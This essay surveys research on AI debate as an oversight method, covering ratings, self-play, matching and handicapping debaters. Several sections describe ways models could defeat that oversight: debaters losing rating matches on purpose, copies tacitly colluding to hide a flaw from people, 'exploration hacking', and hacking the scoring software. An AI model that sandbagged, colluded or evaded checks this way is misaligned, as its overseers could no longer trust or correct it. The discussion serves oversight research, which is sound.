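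Truth advantage did grow with debater strength in a small test in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025). The test used 100 school mathematics problems, five debater models and one judge, and it measured the judge's stated probabilities instead of win rates. The measure is the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gives the true answer after a debater argues for it, minus the same quantity for the false answer. If a judge believes an honest debater with probability 0.8 and a dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. The measure also works for consultancy, where there is no opponent.

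Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, rated the judge as a player too. They gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, and plotted both against its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models that they used as a rough measure of general ability. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but their ratings as debaters stayed flat. The two debaters are rated jointly against the judge, so these ratings don't measure a skill gap between them and aren't evidence that such a gap is harmless.

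Swapping is impossible when one player always writes the answer and the other always criticises it. For such cases, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes tracking how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the truth during training. With a weakened judge, the correlation held up best when the player who wrote the answer could reply to the critic, less well when the critic had the last word, and worst with no critic at all. A falling correlation is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't show whether one player has become too strong for the other or both have become too strong for the judge.

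### Different judges, different ratings

A rating measures how well a debater persuades a particular judge. After the tournament, Khan and colleagues gave the same transcripts to two weaker judges. These are some of the win rates for the first-named debater:

| Match | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Claude 2.1 as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 (16 critiques) against GPT-3.5 (1 draft) | 86.5% | 78.7% | 70.5% |
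| GPT-3.5 (8 drafts) against GPT-4-Turbo (32 drafts) | 18.1% | 25.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-3.5 (16 drafts) against Claude 2.1 (1 draft) | 42.3% | 49.7% | 52.7% |

In the first match, the gap is 323 points with GPT-4-Turbo as judge and 151 with GPT-3.5. In the last match, the two judges disagree about which debater is stronger. Weaker judges are worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, so they make debaters look more equal. A small gap measured with a weak judge is therefore poor evidence that the debaters are well matched.

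Some of the disagreement comes from how drafts were selected. GPT-4-Turbo scored the drafts for every debater that used best-of-N sampling, so the selected drafts were the ones it rated highest. Claude 2.1 with 16 drafts came fourth when GPT-4-Turbo judged, seventh when Claude 2.1 judged and eighth when GPT-3.5 judged. A judge might also favor text written by the same model, but Khan and colleagues saw no clear sign of this in the rankings.

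People differ from AI judges as well. Khan and colleagues collected 519 human judgments of the Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 debaters, which were rated 79 and −60. The results for the two were very similar despite the 139-point gap, and both persuaded people much less than GPT-4-Turbo did, although Claude was only 62 points behind it. This comparison is based on how often the judges were right, not on matches between the models, so it gives no Elo ratings based on human verdicts. But it does suggest that a developer who plans to use human judges needs human verdicts in the rating matches. Carro and colleagues also ran experiments with 507 people and a range of weaker AI judges, and found that debate helped the people correct their judgments but did not help the AI models.

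### One rating for every topic

Khan and colleagues assume that a debater performs equally well on all questions. That may be roughly true of their questions, which all concerned science-fiction stories. But suppose A wins 90% of debates about biology and 30% of debates about law. With equal numbers of each, A wins 60% overall and appears to lead by 70 rating points. A single rating would not show that the debates are badly unequal in both subjects, with A leading by 382 points in biology and trailing by 147 in law. The break-even calculation has the same weakness. An accuracy of 50% could mean that the honest side has an even chance in every debate, or that it always wins on half the topics and always loses on the rest.

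A separate rating for each topic could fix this, but it needs many more debates. Reedi and colleagues offer a partial alternative, a variant called truth Elo, which gives each question a difficulty rating and each pair of debaters a joint rating for how well they lead the judge to the right answer. This separates hard questions from poor debating, but a joint rating can't show which debater is stronger.

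### Debaters that concede

Models trained to be honest often concede when assigned the false answer, even when told not to. The judge then has an easy choice, and debate looks more reliable than it is. Khan and colleagues found that rewording a small part of one prompt made debaters concede on an extra 3% of all questions. When they gave the dishonest debater tips on how to deceive, the judge became more accurate, usually because the debater admitted it was defending the wrong answer.

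Concessions also inflate the measured truth advantage. Suppose the true advantage is 200 points, but the dishonest side concedes a fifth of its debates. The honest side then wins 81% of debates instead of 76%, and the truth advantage appears to be about 250 points. A developer using that estimate would overestimate by about 50 points how large a lead is safe against an opponent that never concedes.

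Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same prompt and had one defend the most tempting wrong answer, which usually had some support in the story. They recommend using debaters' overall Elo rating, rather than the judge's accuracy, to guide improvements, because a debater that concedes loses rating points. They also advise reading transcripts. Counting concessions and recalculating the truth advantage without them would show how much they affect it.

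### Debaters that lose on purpose

All these methods assume that a debater tries to win its rating matches. But if its rating will later determine its opponent or its handicap, a debater could benefit from deliberately losing some matches. Suppose its true lead is 400 points, which would give it a win rate of 91%. If it deliberately loses a third of the debates it would have won, its win rate falls to 61% and its lead appears to be only 75 points. The developer might then consider the pair well matched.

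Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments work only because current models follow instructions to argue truthfully or untruthfully. Engels and colleagues likewise assume that both debaters take part in good faith. They warn that advanced debaters might collaborate to deceive the judge, but treat that problem as outside the scope of their work.

Swapping answers and order doesn't correct for a debater that loses on purpose, because it can do so in all four combinations. A developer can look for suspicious patterns, such as a model that debates worse than it performs on related tests, or one that wins more often when nothing marks the debate as a rating match. A model that underperforms consistently could pass both checks. It is therefore safer to treat the rating as a minimum, since the debater may be capable of being more persuasive than it was in those matches.

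## Pairing debaters of similar strength

A developer can match debaters in four ways. Both debaters can be copies of one model, or one can be an earlier saved version of the other. Two different models with close ratings can also face each other, or a tournament can pair many debaters according to their results so far. Copies are the default because they require the fewest resources and give the most exact match. Their main weakness is that both copies tend to miss the same flaws.

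### Two copies of one model

1. Run the same model as both debaters.
2. Give both copies the same instructions, apart from the answer each one defends.
3. Let them debate before the judge.
4. Reward what the winning copy wrote, and update the one set of weights (the numbers a network learns in training) that both copies share.
5. Repeat with the updated model on both sides.

Someone who only wants a verdict can stop after step 3. Self-play needs no rating matches, and training can't create a skill gap between the copies because any improvement to one also improves the other.

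Irving and colleagues also like that the difficulty rises with the debaters' skill. At the start, Alice only has to beat an opponent as weak as she is. As she improves, so does Bob, and arguments that used to win stop winning. A beginner trained against an expert would lose almost every debate, so the results would give little information about which of its arguments were better.

Two copies of the same model can still have unequal positions, because one may have to speak first. Irving and colleagues suggest three remedies. The copies can write simultaneously, though this may make the game noisier or harder to learn. They can debate twice, swapping the order, and the judge can decide who did better overall, but this doubles what the judge has to read. Or the judge can give the disadvantaged position extra points, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5. Extra points are easiest to add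 if judges award scores rather than name a winner, but Irving and colleagues don't know how to ask people for such scores. They note that win-or-lose verdicts could also work if the random variation in them is large enough compared with the advantage of the speaking position.

Two copies of the same model can also differ in strength depending on which side they argue. A model with a lot of practice at building a case but little at finding faults is stronger when it proposes an answer than when it attacks one. A model that tends to concede when it argues for the false answer is weak on the dishonest side, even against a copy of itself.

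The two copies also have different information, since each knows its own reasoning but sees only what the other writes. Irving and colleagues propose, but didn't test, showing each debater the other's activations from earlier turns, which are the internal values the network computed while writing. Bob could then see that Alice knew her claim was false, even if he couldn't prove it to the judge. They add that training should treat these values as fixed inputs, so that Alice doesn't learn to change her activations to mislead Bob.

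### What self-play training achieved

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael tested self-play training in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Their debater was Llama3-8B, a small open model, and their questions came from the hidden-passage setup. They first trained it to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, then had it debate copies of itself in two-turn debates where both sides wrote simultaneously.

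The researchers let each debate branch to find out which speeches helped. Whenever it was the chosen side's turn, the model wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each. The chosen side had two turns, so each debate had four endings. Each ending was scored only by the judge's confidence in that side, regardless of which answer was true, and an opening speech got the average score of the endings that followed from it. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the better speech in each pair. Each debate yielded three pairs, and the 1,252 questions were each debated twice, once with each side chosen, for a total of 7,512 pairs. They ran two rounds of this training.

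The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts. Before that training, it agreed with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time.

During training, the debater's win rate against an average version from the same run rose from 31% to 67%, and the final version beat the starting one 82.5% of the time. When each version debated a copy of itself, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the final version than with the starting one. Training an adviser for consultancy raised the share of cases in which it convinced the judge from 36% to about half, but did not make the judge more accurate.

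Arnesen and colleagues also tested whether an opponent's replies matter, by comparing debate with three forms of consultancy.

| Format | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One adviser's case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
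| Debate | Both cases together, with replies | 77% |

Most of the gain over single consultancy came from judges seeing a case for each answer. The replies added at most 2 points, and part of that may be due to debaters and advisers being trained differently. Judges were just as accurate in single-turn debates, where nobody could reply.

This limits what the experiment can show about matching, because equal strength matters mainly when a weaker debater would fail to refute false claims, and refutation barely affected these verdicts. The experiment provides better evidence that competition improves the arguments themselves. The final debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting version's, while the trained adviser seemed to quote less and mostly repeated itself. The debaters' skill also carried over to GPT-4o, a judge they had never trained against. Their win rates with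 GPT-4o and with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for advisers, who had apparently learned what impressed one judge.

A more accurate judge is also only a step towards a more truthful model. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that experiments have shown that debate can make judges more accurate, but not yet that it makes models more truthful. The speaker expects debate training to need a great deal of human feedback, and as much investment as developers now put into training on human ratings.

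### Training cycles and opponent pools

Self-play can go in circles. Irving and colleagues describe how:

1. Both debaters learn to be honest, and learn to point out lies along the way.
2. With no lies left to point out, they forget how.
3. One of them starts lying again and wins for a while.

The copies are equally strong throughout, so measuring the skill gap would not reveal the problem. Giving one debater a false answer in every debate means that debaters keep facing lies, which should make this cycle less likely. Individual tactics can still disappear and return. If debaters learn to expose an opponent who buries the judge in detail, the tactic stops winning and they stop using it. After enough training without it, they may lose the ability to expose it, and it will work again.

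An opponent pool is a partial remedy. The developer saves a version of the model at regular intervals and draws opponents from these versions as well as the current one, but updates only the current model. The current model then has to keep beating tactics that recent copies no longer use. The developer can also use the saved versions to test the current model. If it starts losing to a version it used to beat, it has probably forgotten something.

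Using a pool of earlier versions as opponents brings back the skill gap that self-play removes. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, two rounds of training were enough to make the starting version a poor match for the final one. A false argument that only an outdated opponent would fail to refute earns the same reward as one that nobody could refute. Drawing mostly recent versions narrows the gap, but older versions are more likely to use tactics that newer ones have forgotten. A sensible compromise is to train against the pool but rely only on verdicts from debates between copies of the current version.

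Irving and colleagues say that pools are not guaranteed to work and are not always necessary. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo used a pool, but its successors did not.

### Swiss pairing and a pool of prompts

A developer with many debaters can match them by running a Swiss tournament, which pairs debaters at random in the first round and by similar records after that. Suppose eight debaters are spaced 100 rating points apart. Random pairs differ by 300 points on average, while pairs matched perfectly by rating differ by 100. The tournament produces both ratings and close matches without every debater having to meet every other.

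Early rounds of Swiss pairing still contain bad mismatches, so their verdicts are useful for little besides rating debaters. If one debater is much stronger than all the others, Swiss pairing can at best match it with the next strongest, and the debate will still be uneven.

Reedi and colleagues used a Swiss-style tournament to evolve debating prompts within a single model. This gives a developer varied opponents without having to train several models. They evolved each of seven debating styles separately, so a successful style couldn't replace the others and each prompt kept facing different kinds of argument.

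They also compared two versions of the process that differed only in their goal. Prompts earned points for beating each other in one version, while in the other, two prompts worked as a team and earned points when the judge found the right answer. In tests on models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the drop in accuracy from the questions used for evolution to new ones was up to 13.94% smaller with competition, and accuracy on new questions was as good or better.

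That is encouraging for competitive training, but the "up to" figure is from the most favorable comparison, and some of the question sets had as few as three questions. The competing prompts also all ran on the same model weights, so a new prompt could change how the model argued and which evidence it looked for, but couldn't supply a fact the model had never learned.

### Do copies share blind spots?

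Suppose Alice doesn't know that lorries can carry refrigeration units on their roofs. If Bob is her copy, he doesn't know either. The false answer then wins the debate and every rerun, so the test for an unfair win doesn't detect a problem.

A debater can be matched with a copy of itself or with a different model of equal strength, and the choice matters more when the debater is mistaken than when it is lying. Suppose two equally strong models, A and B, each notice 80% of the flaws in other people's arguments. If A knowingly defends a false answer, it may use arguments whose flaws it can see. A copy of A can see them too, so it is about as good an opponent as B. But if A believes its argument, it has already removed the flaws it noticed, and a copy will miss nearly all of the rest. B will still notice 80% of them if the flaws it tends to miss are unrelated to the ones A misses.

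Self-play training makes the problem worse for deliberate lies too. False arguments win when the opposing copy fails to refute them, so training rewards arguments that exploit the blind spots both copies share.

Replacing the copy with another model helps only if the two make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when the two models in a pair both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Having the same developer raised agreement by 2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 7 on the larger, so choosing an opponent from another company removes only a small part of the agreement.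 More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and designs.

Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. Whatever the cause, two models that choose the same wrong answer are poor checks on each other in a debate. The figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often one model is wrong when the other is.

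Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy in another way. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues therefore calculate how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree, and measure how far the actual agreement exceeds that:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

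A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 is the maximum. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions. Independent models would agree on about 81% of them. If these two agree on 90%, their score is about 0.46. The actual measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of leading models became more similar as the models became more capable.

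Neither study tested debate. A model that answers a question wrongly may well spot the error in an argument for that answer when told to look for one, even if it would have made the same argument itself. Neither study measured how many flaws a copy misses that an equally strong but different model would catch. To test the objection directly, researchers could have one model write false arguments, then compare its copy's refutations with those from the different model.

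### Different models with close ratings

To match different models, a developer rates the candidates using the same judge and kind of questions as the real debates, then picks a pair with similar ratings. The gap should be well below 100 points, since even a 100-point lead can noticeably lower the judge's accuracy. Confirming that the gap is this small takes several hundred debates per pair, and the developer has to repeat them whenever either model changes.

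Pairing different models can also give one side a new advantage. Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was right more often on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). The debater that thinks more like the judge may therefore have an advantage in cross-play, but not in self-play, where both resemble the judge equally. Rating the debaters with that judge would include this advantage in the measured gap between them, but wouldn't remove it.

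Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested two pairs of different models: GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They took difficult questions from three expert-level tests and kept 620 where the two models disagreed and one was right. In the debates, each model defended its own answer for five turns. In the alternative, called disagreement resolution, the models looked for the point that their disagreement depended on, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

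| Average accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate debater alone | 35.6% | 35.1% | 35.4% |
| More accurate debater alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |
| Judge after two independent cases | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Judge after a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

Debate did worse than disagreement resolution in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judge and test. It did no better than choosing between the two answers at random, and on average the judges were more accurate when the models never replied to each other. Accepting the answer of the more accurate model (Claude or Kimi) would have beaten debate by 15 points.

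The table shows that these pairs were far from equally accurate on the disputed questions. Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on smaller samples in which each model was right about half the time. Debate still lost in 11 of 12 combinations, averaging 42% against 59%, so the difference in accuracy doesn't explain why debate did badly. But equally accurate models may not be equally persuasive, and without ratings we can't tell whether one model usually out-argued the other.

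The judge gap is a more likely explanation. With GPT-4o and Claude as debaters, disagreement resolution led by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups of judges. Disagreement resolution is easy for a judge, because the models nearly always end up agreeing and the judge nearly always accepts what they agree on. It also relies on both models trying to find the truth, which Jiang and colleagues assume. They concede that a dishonest model would threaten both methods.

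Their experiment didn't test whether dissimilar models catch each other's blind spots. They kept only questions on which one model was right and the other wrong, which excluded every question on which both made the same mistake. They also didn't train the models to debate.

### The strongest model has no equal but itself

The strongest model most needs supervision, but it is also the hardest to pair with a different model of similar strength. If a new model is well ahead of every other, its developer can pair it with a copy, which shares its blind spots, or with a weaker model, which may fail to refute it. A rival company's model might be close enough in strength, but the developer may not be able to train it or inspect its weights. The findings of Kim and colleagues also suggest that the models closest to the strongest one in accuracy are likely to share more of its errors.

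The strongest model could debate a copy of itself, and a somewhat weaker, dissimilar model could then point out anything the copy missed. Any flaw the weaker model found would count fully, but its failing to find one would be only weak evidence that there are none. Another option is to limit the stronger model until the two are evenly matched, which gives up some of its ability.

### Collusion between copies

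Debate discourages collusion by making one debater's gain the other's loss, so a debater who notices a lie and keeps quiet gives up a win. Irving and colleagues warn against weakening this incentive by rewarding both debaters when both seem honest. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the debaters could collect the reward by telling lies that fit together. A debater might also hack the software so that both sides always win, but Irving and colleagues hope that the other debater would win by reporting the attempt.

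Copies of the same model are the debaters most likely to cooperate, even though the game rewards them for competing. Each can predict the other well, and both contribute to training the same weights. If the model has a goal outside the game, such as hiding a certain kind of flaw from people, both copies share it. They can cooperate without exchanging messages, because each can avoid mentioning the flaw and expect the other to do the same. Training would normally end this cooperation, since the first copy to mention the flaw would win and the reward would make it do so again, but this can't happen if neither copy ever mentions it.

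UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, discusses this risk in a 2025 safety case sketch. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The institute uses the term "exploration hacking" for a model avoiding certain arguments so that training won't reinforce them. It also considers collusion with the judge. Training would use an AI model that imitates human judges, and that model might misreport what people would decide.

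Tacit collusion would probably be harder between different models than between copies of the same model, though models with similar training might still manage it. Neither Irving and colleagues nor the institute measured how often copies collude.

### What a safety case requires of training

A win rate of 50% between copies is no evidence of good debating, because two incompetent copies would also split their debates evenly. The safety case therefore asks for more than equal strength. It concerns an AI agent that does research for its developer in an isolated data centre, and it rests on four claims:

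1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by adopting any other way of debating.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small, known share of cases.
3. That share stays as low during use as it was at the end of training.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Matching is mainly relevant to the first claim. Two copies may have stopped improving because small changes to their arguments no longer help, even though a very different strategy would beat them easily. This is a local equilibrium, and a developer can find evidence of it by checking whether further training still improves the debaters. To show that the equilibrium is global, the developer also has to show that strong debaters are possible with realistic computing power, that training can find them, and that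 the models haven't been avoiding arguments that would win.

The institute calls evidence for this last point an exploration guarantee. One suggested test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, the two probably weren't leaving out a winning reply. The test makes the debaters temporarily unequal to check whether their earlier balance was genuine. But if Bob avoids the same arguments during the extra training, Alice will pass when she shouldn't. Another suggestion is to see how much a trusted model can improve each argument when given many attempts. The institute says it doesn't yet know how to get a reliable guarantee.

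The debate format in the sketch isn't symmetrical either. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. The institute chose this format hoping to avoid arguments whose flaw neither debater can find. Since the two have different tasks, the format replaces equal strength with a limit on how much more computing power Bob needs than Alice, which may grow no faster than a fixed power of Alice's computation.

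The second claim also requires people to be reliable enough judges of the questions they have to settle. Under the third, the developer keeps running debates on the system's outputs and retraining it while it is in use. The fourth limits the argument to uses where serious harm would take many bad actions.

As an extra check, the agent's finished research paper has to pass several debates in a row. This adds less safety if the debates share blind spots. If each debate wrongly passed a false paper 20% of the time and the errors were independent, a false paper would pass five debates in a row only about 0.03% of the time. It would still pass all five 20% of the time if the same blind spot caused every error.

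The institute says that current techniques can't support a strong argument of this kind. Commenters on the sketch doubted that better techniques would be enough. One objected that completely ruling out exploration hacking is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem, because it requires getting the model to reveal anything it knows that people could verify. The same commenter expected debaters' Elo ratings to keep rising with more training, so a developer would still have to work out how good the debaters must be before their verdicts can be trusted.

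## Constraining the stronger debater

When no equally strong opponent is available, a developer can handicap the stronger debater by allowing it fewer words or drafts, or by lowering its score. This narrows the skill gap regardless of which debater is telling the truth. A developer can also set a rule that applies to both debaters but hinders a liar more, such as having the judge trust only quotations that software has checked. Such a rule is meant to increase the truth advantage, but it may leave the skill gap as large as before.

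Nobody can handicap the liar directly, because a developer who knew which debater was lying wouldn't need the debate. Ratings show only which debater is stronger, and that debater may be the honest one. Suppose both debaters have a truth advantage of 200 points and one leads by 200. The Elo formula then predicts how often the judge is right:

| Handicap | Stronger debater honest | Stronger debater dishonest | Average |
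|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 50% | 70% |
| 200 points | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 300 points | 64% | 85% | 74% |

The 200-point handicap corrects the judge's decision in many debates where the stronger debater has the false answer, but makes it wrong in some where the stronger debater has the true one. On average the judge becomes more accurate, and making the handicap 100 points too large lowers accuracy by only about 2 points. But these figures are based on the assumption that the handicap doesn't reduce the truth advantage, which is probably too optimistic.

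### Fewer words, fewer turns

Since AI judges favor longer arguments, a tighter word limit should lower the stronger debater's rating. Part of that effect comes from the judges' bias, so the limit may do little with a judge who doesn't favor length. Khan and colleagues tested arguments of 80 to 110 words and of 300 to 350 words with human judges. Across all their experiments with GPT-4 models, which also varied the prompts and questions, the human judges were right in 86% to 92% of debates. Limiting only one debater is also hard on that debater when it is honest, because it may need a paragraph to correct a misleading sentence.

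The effect of taking away a debater's turn seems to depend on the judge and the task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, letting the debater reply to the critic helped the weakened judge, even though the debater used the extra turn for bold type, capital letters and accusations. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on the reading test. GPT-4-Turbo judged about as well at every length, while GPT-3.5-Turbo got noticeably worse after two rounds.

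### Fewer drafts

Best-of-N sampling allows finer control, because a developer can remove drafts one at a time. Khan and colleagues rated Claude 2.1 at 79 with four drafts and 0 with one, averaged over three AI judges. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts, rated −60, this 79-point handicap would lower Claude's predicted win rate from 69% to 59%. Claude would still be favored, and removing drafts could not weaken it further.

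GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts led Claude with four by 62 points. If each halving of its drafts cost GPT-4-Turbo about 40 points, as it did Claude, the two would be level when GPT-4-Turbo had about five drafts. That is only a starting point for rating matches. GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving after 16 drafts, so the first few drafts a developer takes away probably cost it less than 40 points per halving, and the right number may be below five. Going from 32 drafts to 16 would be no handicap at all. (Khan and colleagues suspect that the 32-draft version did no better partly because they had set it to write more varied drafts.)

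Giving debaters fewer drafts to choose from may hurt a dishonest debater more than an honest one, because the scoring model's ratings varied much more among the dishonest debater's drafts, so discarding the weak ones helps that side more. Across the whole tournament, however, the stronger debaters had the larger truth advantage, and that result is based on actual verdicts rather than the scoring model's ratings.

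A developer could instead keep the number of drafts the same but use a worse method to choose among them. Khan and colleagues scored both sides' drafts with GPT-4-Base, whose preferences differed from those of the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, and the judge became less accurate. Making a debater worse at pleasing the judge therefore doesn't necessarily make the verdict more accurate.

### Score offsets

The extra points that Irving and colleagues borrowed from Go to make up for speaking order could also make up for skill. With a judge who reports confidence, a developer could set the offset like this:

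1. Run rating matches with the answers and the order swapped, and record the judge's confidence in the stronger debater's answer each time.
2. Find the level that this confidence exceeds in half the debates, say 70%.
3. In later debates, give the stronger debater the win only when the judge's confidence in its answer is above that level.

This handicap doesn't change the arguments, so the judge still reads the best case that each debater can make. But the faults in the judge's confidence also affect the handicap. If an AI judge is nearly certain of most verdicts, its confidence is of little use to the developer. As with any handicap based on ratings, a debater could also lose some rating matches on purpose to get a smaller handicap.

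Someone who only wants to know how far to trust a verdict can leave the score unadjusted and take the ratings into account afterwards. In the example with a 200-point lead and a 200-point truth advantage, suppose each debater is equally likely to have the true answer. The stronger debater's answer is then right in 65% of the debates it wins, and the weaker debater's in 85% of the debates it wins.

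An offset also changes which tactics training rewards. Irving and colleagues point out that a Go player who is behind will start a large fight, because a player who would lose anyway is no worse off if a risky move fails. A debater that begins with a score penalty is in the same position, and it may gamble by lying. Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other the opposite score. Training would then discourage gambles that lower a debater's expected score, but the judge would have to decide how far ahead the winner is as well as who won.

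### When levelling down makes verdicts worse

A handicap makes a debate fairer by making the stronger debater argue worse. If the advantage of arguing for the truth grows with skill, as it did on the reading test, the handicap also makes the debate less informative.

Suppose the stronger debater leads by 100 points and has a truth advantage of 250, compared with 100 for the weaker one, and that a handicap brings the stronger debater down to the weaker one's level in both respects.

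| Option | Stronger debater honest | Stronger debater dishonest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them unequal | 83% | 61% | 72% |
| Handicap the stronger debater | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Raise the weaker debater to the stronger one's level | 81% | 81% | 81% |

The handicap adds 3 points when the stronger debater is dishonest and subtracts 19 when it is honest. With a lead of 300 points, leaving the debaters unequal would give an average of 63%, about the same as using the handicap.

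A developer who suspects that the stronger model lies on the questions that matter most should look at the dishonest column rather than the average. With a 300-point lead, the judge would be right in 33% of those debates without the handicap and 64% with it. The case for handicapping is therefore strongest when the lead is large or the developer distrusts the stronger model.

### Strengthening the weaker debater

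The last row of the table is the best option if a developer can achieve it. The obvious method is to generate extra drafts. Khan and colleagues found that refining four drafts with eight critiques persuaded the judge less than generating 16 plain drafts, though both took the same number of model calls. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on transcripts of human debates made it a stronger debater, but still weaker than Claude 2.0. Showing Claude 2.1 eight example debates barely helped, and showing it 32 made it worse. None of these methods would close a gap of several hundred points.

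If the weaker debater lacks information, a developer can supply it. In the lorry debate, a full set of drawings would have helped Bob more than sixteen drafts.

Irving and colleagues proposed that debaters who are copies of the same model share their activations. Giving only the weaker debater this access could also offset a skill gap. A copy can plausibly interpret the other's activations because they have the same weights, but a different model would first have to learn how to read them. Bob, the weaker debater, would also still need an argument, because the judge has no more reason to believe "Alice knows this is false" than anything else he says. And if Alice sincerely believes her false answer, Bob won't find a lie in her activations.

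No published experiment seems to have handicapped the stronger of two unequal language-model debaters and checked whether the judge became more accurate. Khan and colleagues varied the number of drafts to get debaters of many strengths, but didn't try to even out a match. The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run. A researcher could take a pair with a known gap, find the number of drafts that brings the win rate to 50%, and compare the judge's accuracy before and after on questions with known answers. Adding debates between two copies of each model would show whether levelling down loses as much accuracy as the invented figures suggest.

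### Making the liar commit

There is more evidence on rules that bind both sides. Irving and colleagues tested one such rule in their game with a hidden handwritten digit. They first trained a judge to recognise digits from a few bright pixels picked at random. Neither debater was trained for the game. Before each move, a search program played out 10,000 possible continuations to see which pixels led to a win.

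In the looser version, the dishonest side won if the judge chose any wrong digit. In the stricter version, the dishonest side had to name its false digit before the first pixel was revealed, and the judge compared only the two named digits.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, no commitment | Honest wins, false digit named first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
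| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

If the liar doesn't have to commit to a digit, the honest side's two or three pixels have to help rule out nine false digits at once, and the liar can switch to whichever one still looks possible. Once the liar has committed to a 9, for example, the honest side can use all its pixels to show that the digit isn't a 9.

The test favored the liar because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as a loss for the honest side if the liar fooled the judge in any of them. They averaged three runs of each game so that a lucky search would not decide the result. Without the averaging, the honest side won on 83.8% of images with four pixels and 87.7% with six.

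A rule that applies to both debaters can still favor the liar if it removes the evidence that would refute the lie. This seems to have happened with another rule in the same game, which barred both debaters from revealing black pixels. The best proof that a 5 isn't an 8 would be a black pixel where the 8 has a stroke, and the honest debater couldn't show one. Successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and Irving and colleagues think this restriction is probably the reason.

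Both debaters used the same amount of search, so the experiment doesn't show how well commitment protects a weaker honest side. Rerunning it with 10,000 continuations for the liar and 1,000 for its opponent would be a simple test. The debaters also couldn't fake the pixels, as they usually can with evidence in prose.

Irving and colleagues tried a version of debate for people, in which two debaters argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel to the judge. If one lied about the color of a spot, the other could expose the lie by revealing a pixel there. If the other debater didn't, the judge could take the claim as true. In informal play, Irving and colleagues found it extremely hard to lie, but they ran no formal experiment.

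### Checked quotations and enforced word limits

In the reading-test debates, verified quotations serve the same purpose as the pixel. Khan and colleagues found that the AI judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, and the same was true in consultancies. The researchers still allowed arguments in the main experiment because people find a bare list of quotations unnatural to read. Of the human judges who answered a feedback survey, 81% said they relied mainly on the quotations.

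Quote verification also hurts weak debaters. Stronger debaters used longer quotations and more verified ones, while weaker debaters invented more quotations and repeated themselves more. Khan and colleagues think GPT-4-Turbo's accurate quoting is probably one reason it was so persuasive. Verification can therefore increase both the truth advantage and the skill gap. A developer who adds it to an unequal debate should measure the gap again.

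Software also has to enforce word limits, because a limit stated only in the prompt gives an advantage to a debater that ignores it. Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 70 words more than the prompt requested, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed closer to the target. Khan and colleagues therefore asked for 100 words and rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

Michael and colleagues had both debaters write their opening statements at the same time, partly so that a liar couldn't build a story around what the honest side had already said. The debaters then took turns, which is easier for a judge to follow. The reasoning for simultaneous openings is plausible, but the researchers didn't compare them with an alternative.

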